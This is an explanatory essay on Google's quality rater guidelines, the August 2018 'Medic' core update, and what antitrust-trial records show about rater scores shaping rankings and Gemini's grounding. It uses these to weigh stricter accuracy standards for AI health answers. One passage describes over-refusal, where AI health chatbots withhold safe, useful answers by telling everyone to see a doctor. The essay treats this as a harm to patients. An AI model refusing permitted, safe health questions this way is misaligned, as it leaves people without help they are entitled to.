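# Google's health-page standard, the 2018 "Medic" update and accuracy standards for AI medical answers

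## Quality raters, high-stakes pages and AI health answers

Google pays contractors around the world to score samples of its search results and asks them to judge pages that can affect a reader's health more strictly than most other pages. On 1 August 2018, the company released a broad update to its ranking systems. Many health sites dropped in the results, as did many sites unrelated to health, and the search industry came to call the update "Medic". Some of the sites that dropped then or in later updates belonged to doctors, researchers and care providers.

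AI systems now answer a large share of health questions, and some of the answers are wrong. A stricter accuracy standard is the natural proposal. The 2018 update is a precedent for how such a standard affects those it isn't aimed at only if the update applied the raters' standard and Google was targeting health. When the update came out, Google would not confirm that it was targeting health.

### How a search engine ranks pages

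Google's guide for site owners divides search into three stages, the first two of which happen before anyone types a query. During crawling, programs fetch pages from the web, often by following links from pages they have already visited. During indexing, software analyses the text, images and video on each page and stores the results in a very large database called the index. During serving, the system matches a person's query against the index and returns pages in an order that depends on hundreds of factors, including the person's location and language. Google does not accept payment for a higher ranking.

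Search results have to be ordered by quality as well as relevance, and software has difficulty judging quality. According to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a public overview of the rating programme, the ranking systems often cannot determine from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. They instead use "signals", which are clues that tend to go with quality, such as the number of good pages that link to a page.

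A signal of this sort is a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for one that is hard to check. If forty hospitals link to a page about insulin, the page is probably sound, but counting the links doesn't confirm that the dose is correct. A nurse's accurate page on the same subject may have no links.

### What quality raters do

Google calls relevance and trustworthiness "ultimately human judgments" and relies on quality raters to make them. Quality raters are contractors who score search results against Google's published guidelines. Outside firms employ them, and there were about 16,000 in late 2023. Google requires raters to know the language and the place they rate for, be comfortable with a search engine and pass a test on the guidelines, but it does not list medical training as a requirement.

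A typical task starts with a sample of searches, perhaps a few hundred. In a side-by-side test, the rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed ranking change and one without, and says which is better and why. Raters also score individual pages on Page Quality and Needs Met. Page Quality runs from Lowest to Highest and measures how well a page achieves its purpose; a page with a harmful purpose immediately gets the Lowest score. Needs Met measures how useful the page is for the particular search. An excellent page on flu would score well on Page Quality but fail on Needs Met if the person had asked about measles. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 719,326 search quality tests and 4,781 launched changes for 2023.

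Google uses raters' scores in bulk, to measure its systems and to give them good and bad examples. No single rating moves a page up or down. Hobo Web's *DOJ v. Google Disclosure* quotes a court opinion in the US government's antitrust case that lists rater scores among the data behind one family of ranking models.

Google classes health pages as "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), a label for topics where bad information could harm a person's health, finances or safety, or harm society. Raters apply very high Page Quality standards to these topics. Google gives the example of seasonal flu, which puts many people in hospital each year and kills some of them, so a page about it counts as YMYL. A flu reference page on a medical site with an excellent reputation earns the Highest score.

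Raters look for expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, or E-A-T. Google gives the example of a health site produced by a medical institution, with content from doctors. Google (2022) added a fourth quality, the creator's first-hand experience, in December of that year, which changed the initials to E-E-A-T. Google treats trust as the most important of the four, and its definition of trust includes accuracy. But a rater with no medical training can confirm that a page names a doctor much more easily than that the doctor is right, so a listed credential becomes another proxy for accuracy.

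### Core updates and August 2018

Google changes its search systems thousands of times a year, mostly in small ways. Several times a year it makes a broad change to its ranking systems, called a core update. Google says these updates do not target specific sites or pages, and compares them to revising a list of one's twenty favourite restaurants. A restaurant can move down the list because new ones have opened or others have improved, even if it has not become bad.

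The comparison is a little convenient for Google, but its point about evidence is fair. A demotion is a fall in a page's or site's position in search results, whether or not anyone intended it. Rankings are relative, so every promotion demotes something else. A collateral demotion happens when a sound site falls because of a change that Google meant to lower unsound sites or raise better ones. Showing that this happened to a doctor's site requires evidence that the site was sound and some knowledge of the change's purpose, as well as evidence that the site lost traffic.

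Google's core update of 1 August 2018 finished rolling out within about a week. The search journalist Barry Schwartz nicknamed it "Medic" because health sites seemed so prominent among those affected. Search consultants reported 325 affected sites to him, and almost half were medical. Firms that track "visibility", an estimate of a site's search presence based on its keywords and positions, also recorded large changes for health sites, though finance, retail and entertainment sites were affected too. Google would not confirm that it had targeted health. Schwartz reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Aug. 1 core algorithm update* that he showed the company his data and a spokesperson referred him to its earlier statements. Those statements described the update as broad and global and said there was "nothing wrong" with pages that now did less well.

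### How a written answer differs from a ranked list

With a ranked list of search results, the reader opens a few pages, notices who wrote them and decides what to believe. An AI system takes over that step and writes one answer. In remarks that PhillyVoice reprinted, Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Diego, describes the result as an "executive summary" that saves a person from combing through 10, 20 or 30 links.

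An AI system can answer a health question from training alone, with a language model composing a reply from patterns it learned from an enormous body of text, without looking anything up. In that case, no sentence is based on a particular page. The system can also run a search first, give the model text from the retrieved pages, and have it write a summary with links. Many products combine the two methods, using training to fill gaps in what the retrieved pages supply, and the reader usually cannot tell which parts came from which.

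A quality standard for AI answers has to cover the answer itself as well as the pages it draws on. In a ranked list, a harmful error is on a publisher's page, and the search engine's fault is ranking that page too high. An AI system can start from ten sound pages and still get the answer wrong by mixing up two drugs or leaving out a warning. AI answers also have less room for publishers. In Pew Research Center's study of Google searches from March 2025, the typical AI summary was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. A page that falls from second to ninth in a ranked list is still listed, but a page that the AI system doesn't cite is missing from the answer altogether.

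Grounding is the degree to which an answer's cited sources support its statements. It is worth measuring, but a perfectly grounded answer can still repeat a source's mistake or omit a fact crucial to a particular patient. Testers therefore also use rubrics, which are physician-written lists of points that a good answer to a given question should contain or avoid. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work with hundreds of physicians on realistic scenarios and on rubrics that cover accuracy, safety and when to send someone to a doctor, among other things.

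An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google shows above its ordinary search results without the user asking for one. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is something people open on purpose. They can talk to it at length, adding symptoms or test results, and it can prompt them for missing details. The difference is shrinking, because Google has joined AI Overviews to AI Mode, its conversational form of search, in a single experience, according to its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Google has also partly updated its guidelines for quality raters, adding examples of AI Overviews in September 2025, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

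### How many people ask AI about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they had used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults had used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use was much more common among people under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%). Of the users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 5% found it unhelpful, but these ratings measure satisfaction and are very weak evidence of accuracy.

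Other surveys give similar figures. West Health (2026), reporting on a survey with Gallup in late 2025, put the share of users at one in four adults, or over 66 million people. The health policy organisation KFF found in early 2026 that 41% of those who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. This group made up 13% of the public, which again implies that about a third of adults are users. However, a July 2026 YouGov survey found that a third of American adults saw no advantage in AI tools for health information.

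The best worldwide figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions by July 2026, up from the 230 million it reported when it first announced a dedicated health service. In its January report, covered in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked such questions and that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health.

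AI Overviews probably reach even more people, although Google's published total covers every subject. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put it at over 2.5 billion users a month in *I/O 2026*. Health questions trigger the summaries unusually often. The search analytics firm Newzdash found them on about 60% of health queries and 5% of breaking-news queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026). They appeared on more than 82% of the 50,807 German health queries in a study reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. For searches of all kinds, two firms measured shares of 43% and 48% in July 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

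### Who a strict standard could harm

A legitimate provider is a publisher, clinic, charity or developer whose health information or service meets accepted medical standards. It need not be large or well known. A strict standard for AI answers could hurt such providers in two different ways.

Publishers depend on AI systems to cite their pages. A rule that lets a system cite only government agencies and large hospitals would be easy to check, but it would exclude a small charity with the best page on a rare disease. Publishers can also lose out without a strict rule. In the German study, YouTube was the most cited domain, ahead of medical and government sites.

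Clinics and developers that offer AI health tools face a different risk, because a standard would apply directly to their product. The best-known tools belong to very large companies. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* names Microsoft's Copilot Health and OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. But a clinic might also run a small chatbot for questions after surgery. If a regulator required physician-written tests on the scale that OpenAI describes, OpenAI could pay for them, but the clinic might shut its chatbot down. A hospital that publishes advice and also runs a chatbot could face both risks, and a remedy for one would not reduce the other.

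Patients can also lose out through over-refusal, which means withholding an answer that would have been safe and useful, for example by telling everyone to see a doctor whatever they ask. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 22% of adults gave low or no cost as a reason for turning to a chatbot, and 18% gave embarrassment about the subject. Telling these people to see a doctor serves them poorly. Doctors may notice the loss too. PBS quotes Bobby Mukkamala, as president of the American Medical Association, welcoming patients who arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI, though he regards it as an assistant, not an expert.

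All of these harms are false positives, in which the standard penalises a sound site or answer. A physiotherapist's accurate page on back pain, for example, might fall far down the search results because it lists no credentials. A false negative occurs when the standard lets a harmful site or answer through, such as a chatbot telling a man with crushing chest pain to take an antacid and go to bed.

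Making a check stricter usually means it misses fewer harmful answers but withholds more sound ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful (the figures are invented), a check that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones stops 45 harmful answers and misses 5. It also stops 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the answers it withholds were fine. Reducing both errors would require a better check rather than a stricter setting on the same one. The errors also differ in severity, since one missed heart attack may outweigh a great many needless refusals.

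We therefore need evidence on whether a regulator or a company can hold AI health answers to a stricter standard of accuracy without cutting off legitimate providers and their patients, and on whether we can learn anything about the odds from the record of August 2018.

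## How the rater standard is written and how it reaches rankings

Google revises its guidelines for quality raters about once a year. The May 2019 edition is in the congressional record because Genius Media Group attached a copy to a statement for a House antitrust subcommittee that July. Google issued that edition nine months after the August 2018 update, so raters may have used slightly different wording in the summer of 2018.

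### What Google asked of medical pages

Google's *General Guidelines* (2019) required high E-A-T medical advice to come from people or organisations with "appropriate medical expertise or accreditation", to be written in a professional style, and to be edited, reviewed and updated regularly. Pages on scientific topics had to represent well-established scientific consensus where it existed. Information pages on YMYL topics also had to meet "a high standard for accuracy".

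Expertise, style and regular review make the advice more likely to be right, but only consensus and accuracy concern whether it is right. Because the wording is "expertise or accreditation", a researcher with no clinical licence could qualify, and so could a charity whose staff know one disease very well, provided that a rater could find out about that expertise.

Google also treated patients and their families as experts on their own experience. Its example was a forum where people described how long their relatives had lived with liver cancer. Google counted this as "everyday expertise" and rated the page High. Recommendations about treatment were still supposed to come from doctors or other health professionals.

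Google told raters that its worked examples were very important, and it gave the Highest rating to four medical ones: a body mass index calculator from part of the National Institutes of Health, a meningitis page from a nonprofit research group, a flu page and a page from a famous hospital. The explanations beside them are mostly about the publisher. Google cited a Wikipedia article on the hospital's place in a magazine's ranking and concluded that "Users can trust medical information on this website." Google noted that the calculator worked, but none of the four explanations mentions checking a medical statement on the page.

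### The 2022 rewrite and the current edition

In 2019 Google defined YMYL by type of page. Any page with advice or information about health, drugs, diseases, mental health or nutrition counted, so a post about packed lunches could fall in the same category as a page on chemotherapy.

Google rewrote the definition around potential harm in July 2022. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters guidelines updated today*, the change log described a new focus on topics that require "a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm". The version in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) covers harm to the reader, to other people the reader's actions affect, and to society. A topic can qualify because it is dangerous in itself or because, as with heart attack symptoms, even mild inaccuracies could hurt someone.

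Google now treats YMYL as a spectrum and gives raters a table of examples. The table lists when to go to the emergency room as clearly YMYL, how often to replace a toothbrush as possibly YMYL, and how often to wash jeans as not YMYL. A rater who can't decide asks whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends. This is an improvement for small health publishers, at least on paper, because a dentist's note about toothbrushes no longer has to meet the same standard as a page about chest pain.

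The current edition, which added the AI Overview examples, dates from 11 September 2025. It also updated the YMYL definitions, but a spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) said it "makes no change to our rating guidance". The document grew by one page, to 182. Search Engine Roundtable reported that the new examples resembled those for featured snippets and knowledge panels, the boxes of quoted text and facts that Google had shown above its results for years. The resemblance is a weakness, because an AI summary can misstate an accurate source in ways that a quoted passage rarely does.

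Google does not seem to have published a 2026 edition since. *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (TheGuideX, 2026), from a search-marketing site, was still based on the 182-page edition in April. In October, Google did update its public help page for site owners to explain how raters review a page's main content, according to *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026).

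### A rating, step by step

A Page Quality task gives the rater a web address and a grid for recording observations. The steps below follow the 2019 and 2025 editions. The main difference is that the 2025 edition makes harm a separate step.

| Step | What the rater does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Works out why the page exists | Intent |
| Harm | Looks for content that could hurt people, whoever published it | Accuracy, if the error is serious and visible |
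| Topic | Decides how far the topic is YMYL | Neither accuracy nor a proxy; it sets the bar |
| Main content | Reads or uses the page | Accuracy, as far as a lay reader can judge it, plus effort and style |
| Creator | Looks for an author, an "about" page and contact details | A proxy |
| Reputation | Searches for what independent sources say about the site and author | A proxy |
| Score | Sets a slider between Lowest and Highest | Everything above, combined |

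Few bad health pages fail at the purpose step, since most people who give bad advice believe it.

The harm step is the best protection in the guidelines against trusting credentials too much. In the 2025 edition, Google warns that harmful pages can look "official", "expert" or "authoritative", and tells raters to check government and university sites too. Still, the rater has to recognise the harm, and a page that gives an adult dose for a child is much harder to catch than one that recommends drinking bleach.

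In the content step, Google asked raters in 2019 to spend "a few minutes" examining the page before drawing a conclusion. A rater with no medical training can test accuracy in that time only by comparing the page with others, so in practice the test is whether it agrees with the consensus. This works for childhood fever, which many hospital pages cover, but works badly for a rare disease that only a few pages cover or a treatment that changed last year. Google knew about the general problem by 2018, when an internal document, quoted by Oard (2023) in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, included the warning "Raters may not understand technical queries".

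How the rater identifies a page's creator depends on the kind of site. The rater treats a hospital as the author of everything on its site, looks for a named journalist on a magazine article, and accepts a username on a forum. In 2019 Google said that YMYL sites "generally need satisfying information about who is responsible" for their content.

To judge a site's reputation, the rater searches for its name, excluding the site's own pages, and reads news stories, reviews and Wikipedia. If these contradict the site's description of itself, the rater trusts the outside sources. Recommendations from professional societies count as strong evidence where a topic needs expertise. If the rater finds nothing about a small organisation's reputation, that counts neither for nor against it.

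### An accurate page with no credentials

Suppose an emergency physician writes an accurate, up-to-date page about when a feverish child needs emergency care. She signs it "Maria", her site has no "about" page, and nobody else has written about the site.

The page has a helpful purpose and does no harm. Its topic is clearly YMYL, so the rater applies the strictest standard. The rater compares Maria's warning signs with those on two hospital sites and finds that they agree. The page has now passed every step that checks whether its advice is right.

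Then the rater looks for the author and finds only a first name. Google's 2019 edition lists an unsatisfying amount of information about the site or its creator as a mark of a Low page, and inadequate information as a mark of a Lowest one. The rater searches for the site's reputation and finds nothing, which should be neutral. The allowance for personal experience doesn't apply, because Maria is giving medical advice, not describing her own child's illness. A strict rater would probably choose Low and a lenient one Medium.

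If Maria then adds two lines with her full name, specialty, hospital and the date of her last review, the rater can find her on the hospital's staff list. The page could now get a High rating, even though its medical statements haven't changed. In 2019, Google allowed that rating even for a site with no reputation.

Raters can also make the opposite error of passing an inaccurate page. Suppose a respected hospital leaves an outdated dose on its fever page. The page would easily pass the checks on its creator and reputation, and only a rater who happened to look up the dose would catch the mistake.

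The rule is still defensible, because the rater represents readers such as a worried parent, who can't tell Maria's page from a crank's either. Adding the two lines also takes little effort. But the doctor has to know that they matter, and some people who know a condition well have no title to put in them. Maria is invented, though one of the sites in the case reports below belonged to physicians and didn't list their credentials.

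### What Google says about ratings and rankings

A Low rating from one rater would not change where Maria's page ranks. Google (2023) said that raters' scores "don't directly influence ranking", and it has repeated this for years. This is believable because people could never rate every page on the web, so Google could not rank pages by looking up their scores. In May 2026 John Mueller, who speaks for Google to site owners, said that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported the remark but added that the guidelines are a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

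Ratings can affect Maria's page even if no one has rated it, because side-by-side tests help Google decide which changes to make. Google also combines raters' scores into a metric called IS, and some details of how it works came out in the antitrust trial. One version covers the top five positions on the page. In the weights Oard set out, the first result counts fully, the second counts half and the fifth counts a fifth. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for Search, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower IS by about half a point.

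Suppose an engineer proposes a change that happens to lower anonymous health pages in the rankings. Raters, who have learned to prefer named experts, score the new results higher. Their scores count in favour of launching the change, and if Google launches it, Maria's page falls along with thousands of others that no rater has seen.

A good rater score doesn't guarantee a launch. Google also tests changes on real users, and staff have been reminded not to take the score too seriously. An internal document from 2021 calls it "an approximation of user utility". Rater preference influences Google's choices, probably strongly, but nobody outside the company can say how often it decides them.

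### What the antitrust case revealed

The US government's antitrust case against Google also showed that the company uses ratings to train some of its ranking systems. Training ties ratings to rankings more closely than testing does, because the ratings help shape the system itself instead of only helping people choose between two finished systems.

Oard, an expert witness for the government, showed the court a list of six ranking components and the data behind each. Google had fine-tuned two of them, RankBrain and DeepRank, on rating data. It had tuned the settings of Navboost, which draws on users' clicks, to maximise the IS ratings of the results. It had used ratings to train the parts of QBST and Term Weighting that feed into the final ranking, and had trained RankEmbedBERT on documents, queries, click logs and rating data.

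Oard adapted this list from a slide by Google's expert, Edward Fox, so the two sides do not seem to have disputed it. Oard used it to argue that Google trained its systems on the same kind of score that it then used to compare itself with Bing, which he called "teaching to the test", and that its measured lead was therefore too large. The evidence is more credible here because nobody in the case was trying to prove anything about doctors' websites.

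The clearest statement is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September to settle the remedies. The court found that RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on human raters' scores and a share of 70 days of search logs (the percentage is redacted in the public version). RankEmbed gave better results than earlier ranking models, though Google trained it on a hundredth of the data they had needed. The court ordered Google to share the click and query data behind the model with qualified competitors, but the government had conceded that Google could keep the raters' scores.

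RankEmbed turns a query and a page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Pages whose numbers are close to the query's score well, even if they don't contain the same words. A parent who types "baby burning up won't feed" can therefore reach a page titled "Fever in infants".

The court's findings and Google's denials are compatible, because a trained model does not store a table of the ratings it learned from. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the process as "one score moves no page, but together they train ranking". Suppose raters score 10,000 pages (an invented number) and Google trains a model on the results. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its scores resemble the raters' scores. Google then runs the model on billions of pages that nobody has rated. A rater who gives one fever page a low score does not push that page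 down the results, but the rating very slightly changes how the model scores every similar page, including that one.

Google's statements that ratings do not "directly" affect rankings are accurate, but raters' preferences still affect rankings indirectly. Google has become somewhat more open about this. In the 2019 edition, it told raters only that their work would "evaluate search engine quality". By 2024, Google's *General Guidelines* also said that ratings improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". That is a reasonable lay description of training data, although few site owners would recognise it as one.

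The trial record shows a way for the raters' medical standard to reach rankings, but it doesn't establish how much of the standard reached them, or when, or that it drove the August 2018 update. The court's description does not separate Page Quality scores, which take E-A-T into account, from Needs Met scores. If Google trained RankEmbed mostly on Needs Met scores, the model learned a lot about relevance but little about credentials. Fox's expert report is from 2022, four years after the update. Google's researchers published BERT, the language model in RankEmbedBERT's name, in October 2018, so that version almost certainly arrived after the update.

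### From RankEmbed to Gemini's answers

RankEmbed also plays a part in Google's AI products, because Gemini can search for web pages and answer from them. Engineers call this step "grounding" too, but here the word means fetching sources rather than measuring how well they support the answer.

Google uses FastSearch to fetch the pages. The District Court found that FastSearch uses RankEmbed signals to produce a short ranked list for the model to read. It is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality than the full ranking. A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so the choice of pages matters a great deal.

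The U.S. Department of Justice's earlier *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) makes the same connection. It consists of partly redacted notes from a conversation among Nayak, the expert witness James Allan, lawyers and consultants. According to the notes, FastSearch demonstrates the quality of RankEmbed, and Google uses FastSearch to ground responses in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, a cloud service for other companies.

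Nayak had a reason to praise RankEmbed that day. The relevant part of the notes is about how competitors could reverse-engineer Google Search if a court made Google share its data. The better RankEmbed looked, and the less data it needed, the stronger Google's case against sharing. That makes his praise less reliable, but it doesn't cast doubt on the basic fact that FastSearch depends on RankEmbed, which the court also found based on sworn testimony from another Google executive.

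A demoted site could lose search traffic and disappear from AI answers for the same reason. If training on raters' scores made RankEmbed score pages from well-known institutions higher, Maria's page would score lower for questions about fever. FastSearch retrieves only a few documents, so it might omit her page, and Gemini would then answer without it. The same could happen in a chatbot that a clinic builds on Vertex AI. The clinic's developers would have trouble noticing, because Vertex customers receive information from the FastSearch results but not the ranked results themselves.

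That chain may not always hold, however. The notes describe a separate signal, Q* (pronounced "Q star"), as Google's measure of a document's quality, and Google uses more than a hundred raw signals in all. RankEmbed mainly compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page, although the notes also mention unspecified "other signals". A core update could lower a site's ranking through Q* without changing its RankEmbed scores, and the site might then do better in Gemini than in the ranked list. A traffic chart can't show whether this happened, so someone would have to track how often Gemini used the site's pages before and after the update.

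Publishers who write about rare diseases have a further reason to worry, because according to the notes RankEmbed is very good on common queries but "can perform poorly for tail queries", meaning unusual ones. The court, relying on Nayak's trial testimony, found that RankEmbed particularly helped with unusual queries. Both may be right. RankEmbed could well improve the results for a rare disease when it is combined with a hundred other signals in the full ranking. FastSearch appears to rely on it much more heavily, so the weakness would show there. If so, FastSearch could miss a small charity's page even if it was the best one on a rare disease and no one had ever demoted it.

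It is also unclear how far this applies to AI Overviews. They run on a branch of the Gemini family, and the court said in general terms that Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, but Nayak's notes mention only Vertex AI and the Gemini app. Either way, Google says it tested AI Overviews with its rating programme and side-by-side comparisons, and that on YMYL queries it sets "an even higher bar" for showing information from reliable and trustworthy sources. Because that bar applies to sources, Maria's missing credentials could count against her a second time.

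These systems have probably changed since the trial. Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a larger role. In November 2026 the company published a new document on how it chooses the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*).

Other companies' chatbots do not depend on Google's ranking in the same way. Microsoft grounds some Copilot answers in Bing results. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, but Google declined. OpenAI has since worked on its own search index. A doctor's site that fell in Google's results could therefore still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

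## Ranking data from the August 2018 update

If Google had built the raters' medical standard into its rankings by August 2018, health sites should have moved in the rankings more than other sites that month, and health sites with anonymous authors should have done worst. Only Google could check this directly. Outsiders have to rely on a survey of site owners and on records from tracking firms, which run large sets of searches every day and log the sites that appear.

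### The survey behind the nickname

On 2 August, the day after the update began, Barry Schwartz published an open call, Search Engine Roundtable's *Tell Us How You Were Impacted By The Google August 1st Update* (2018). He asked for winners as well as losers, let them stay anonymous and encouraged them to tell their colleagues. He sorted the sites into categories by hand. Six days later, he reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Medic Update* (2018) that over 42% of more than 300 sites were in health, medicine, fitness or healthy living. He thought the real share might be closer to 50%, because many shops he had filed under e-commerce sold health products.

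That figure is a share of the people who filled in a form, and an update that treats every subject alike could produce it. Suppose an update hits 10,000 sites at random, of which 1,000 are health sites (all these numbers are invented). If 2% of the other owners fill in the form, they send 180 replies. If 13% of the health owners do, perhaps because they depend more on search traffic, they send 130. Health sites then account for 130 of 310 replies, or 42%, but only 10% of the sites hit. If instead all owners reply at the same rate and health owners normally send 10% of the replies, a jump to 42% means the update was about six and a half times as likely to hit a health site as any other. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what share of the replies usually comes from health owners.

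Schwartz's partial reply was that he had run surveys like this before and had "never seen such a deep concentration" in one niche. If roughly the same readers answer each time, their habits affect every survey equally and the jump is real. That's a fair point, but he gave no figures for the earlier surveys. People had also started talking about a health update before he published his results, which may have led more owners of health sites than usual to respond.

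His next survey gives a rough baseline. After the March 2019 core update he collected more than 500 responses, and the health share was 10 percentage points lower than in August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Revealing The Google March 2019 Core Update Survey Results* (2019). That puts the share somewhere between 30% and 40%, for an update he said he would not consider calling a medical one. This baseline is too high because he had emailed over 300 of the August respondents to invite them to take part. But even if all 300 replied, in the same proportions as in August, health sites would still account for about a fifth of the other 200 replies.

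So health owners seem to send in between a fifth and two-fifths of the replies after a large update, whatever its purpose. August was higher, and a real excess is likely. It is much smaller than the 42% suggests to someone who assumes that health sites are a small corner of the web. (If the March update also hit health sites unusually hard, the true baseline is lower and the August excess is bigger.)

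### What the tracking firms measured

Figures from tracking firms are better evidence than the survey because they don't rely on volunteers. Search Engine Land gathered several of these figures in the week after the update.

Moz, a search software company, expresses each day's movement in search results as a temperature. On 1 August health was the hottest category, at 124°F, but every category was above 100. On the other three days of heavy movement, other categories were hotter than health. SEMrush gave health a score of 9.4, the same as 19 of its other 24 sectors, including games, pets and law. The lowest score was 8.7, for travel. With 20 sectors tied at such a high score, the scale probably can't distinguish between movements that large, so these scores neither show nor rule out a larger effect on health.

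RankRanger looked at how often the top result stayed the same and found unusual movement in health, finance and home goods. In home goods, the share of top results that matched the earlier ones fell from 91% to 83%, which a medical standard doesn't explain.

All of these figures measure how much rankings moved, not whether they rose or fell. When a page about insulin drops, the page that replaces it is usually also about insulin, so health could show more movement than any other category without health sites losing anything as a group.

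The best source on whether health sites rose or fell is SISTRIX, a German firm whose visibility index covers many thousands of sites. SISTRIX's *Google's August algorithm update strengthens as roll out continues* lists 19 typical winners and 19 typical losers in British results between 3 and 6 August. Five of the winners are clearly health sites or health sections, compared with nine to twelve of the losers, depending on whether a supplement shop, a site about cosmetic procedures and a parenting site are counted. This suggests that health sites did worse than others, at least among the big movers that SISTRIX picked out.

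The ranking data don't suggest that the update sorted good medical sites from bad ones. The alternative-health site draxe.com lost 21% of its visibility, but patient.info lost 27% and the site of the National Health Service in Wales lost about 18%. The charity Diabetes UK gained 13%, while diabetes.co.uk, a different site, lost 23%. SISTRIX warned that some of the Welsh pages duplicated text on the main NHS site, a problem unrelated to medical quality.

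SISTRIX also said that most of the winners were YMYL sites, but the definition then in use included any page where a reader could buy something. The biggest winner on the list, an online laptop shop, therefore qualifies. That makes the statement weak evidence that the update targeted health sites, although people have often repeated claims like it as proof. SISTRIX found that 56% of all large domains had changed by more than 5%, which is too many for the update to have been about health alone.

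Searchmetrics, another tracking firm, later sorted the 250 biggest winners and 250 biggest losers of 2018 by industry. Health sites made up 8% of each group, according to Netimperative, so search traffic seems to have moved between health sites more than away from them. The figures cover the whole year and therefore reflect other updates as well as August's.

### Whether credentials explain the losses

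The idea that Google had started to enforce E-A-T came mainly from search consultants. Haynes (2018), in *My thoughts on the August 1, 2018 Google Algorithm Update*, argued that the update mostly affected YMYL sites and was primarily about Google's ability to judge their expertise and trustworthiness. Her main example was a search for "keto diet". The site that ranked first in July, which sold a product and had no "about" page and little outside reputation, dropped sharply in the rankings. The new top result was Diet Doctor, whose named authors were physicians.

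Haynes's comparison illustrates the theory well, but it covers only one pair of sites, which she chose after seeing who had won. Later ranking changes also weakened it. Google's rankings shifted again in the autumn of 2018, and Diet Doctor was among the August winners that lost ground, according to SISTRIX's *Google Algorithm Change hints of Medic Rollback*, though nothing suggests that its physicians had lost their qualifications. Haynes also noted that most of the sites she monitored had not changed significantly in August.

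Glenn Gabe, a consultant who listed more than 210 affected sites in a spreadsheet, thought Google had probably adjusted something that mattered for YMYL pages, though many of the listed sites offered song lyrics, coupons, games or entertainment. For GSQi's *Analysis and Findings From The August 1, 2018 Google Algorithm Update* (2018), he crawled 10,000 pages on each of several sites that had fallen in the rankings. Two of the health sites had weak or missing author information. They also had near-empty pages, pop-ups, or advertisements every paragraph or two, as did fallen sites in other fields. A recipe site with well-known writers also fell. Gabe didn't report the same crawl for sites that held steady, so we can't tell how common these faults were among them.

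CanIRank (2018), which sells search software, compared 33 sites that had fallen with 18 that had risen, on 27 features that might explain the difference. Sites with a convincing "about" page did slightly better, as would be expected if credentials mattered. The correlation with the change in traffic was 0.24, with a p-value of 0.09, which means a link at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. The length of an article compared with its competitors had a correlation of 0.50. When 27 features are tested, one or two are likely to look significant by luck. Of the results CanIRank reported, only length remains significant after a standard correction for this.

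I wouldn't rely much on any of this, and CanIRank itself called its study closer to "an aggregation of anecdotes" than valid research. Its staff scored the pages by judgement and estimated traffic from outside data. The sample also included travel, finance and shopping sites, where medical credentials could hardly matter, so averaging across all the sites might have hidden a real effect within health.

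### Google's account and the question of a target

Google's public position hardly changed over the next year. On 1 August, Danny Sullivan, who speaks for Google Search, tweeted that there was "nothing specific to do" for site owners (Search Engine Roundtable, 2018). He recommended the raters' guidelines to anyone who wanted to know what Google considers great content. The next day he repeated Google's usual denial that raters directly influence the algorithm. Search Engine Roundtable reported that when someone asked him about health two weeks later, he replied that a broad core update involves "all searches".

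The most specific denial that the update targeted YMYL or health sites is second-hand. Gary Illyes of Google spoke at a conference in Brazil that August, and Pedro Dias, a former Google employee who interviewed him on stage, tweeted a summary. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Medic Update Was Not Designed To Target YMYL Or Health Sites* (2018), Dias quoted Illyes as saying that the effect on such sites was "just a happy coincidence". The exact wording depends on one tweet, but the claim is consistent with everything else Google said.

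Illyes described what Google designed the update to do, while the tracking firms recorded what happened, so their accounts don't conflict. Google (2019) said that raters' feedback was part of the testing for every broad core update, so a general change could have scored well partly because of its effect on medical results, even if no engineer was aiming at health. In that case, "coincidence" would be a poor description of the effect, even though "not designed to target" would be accurate.

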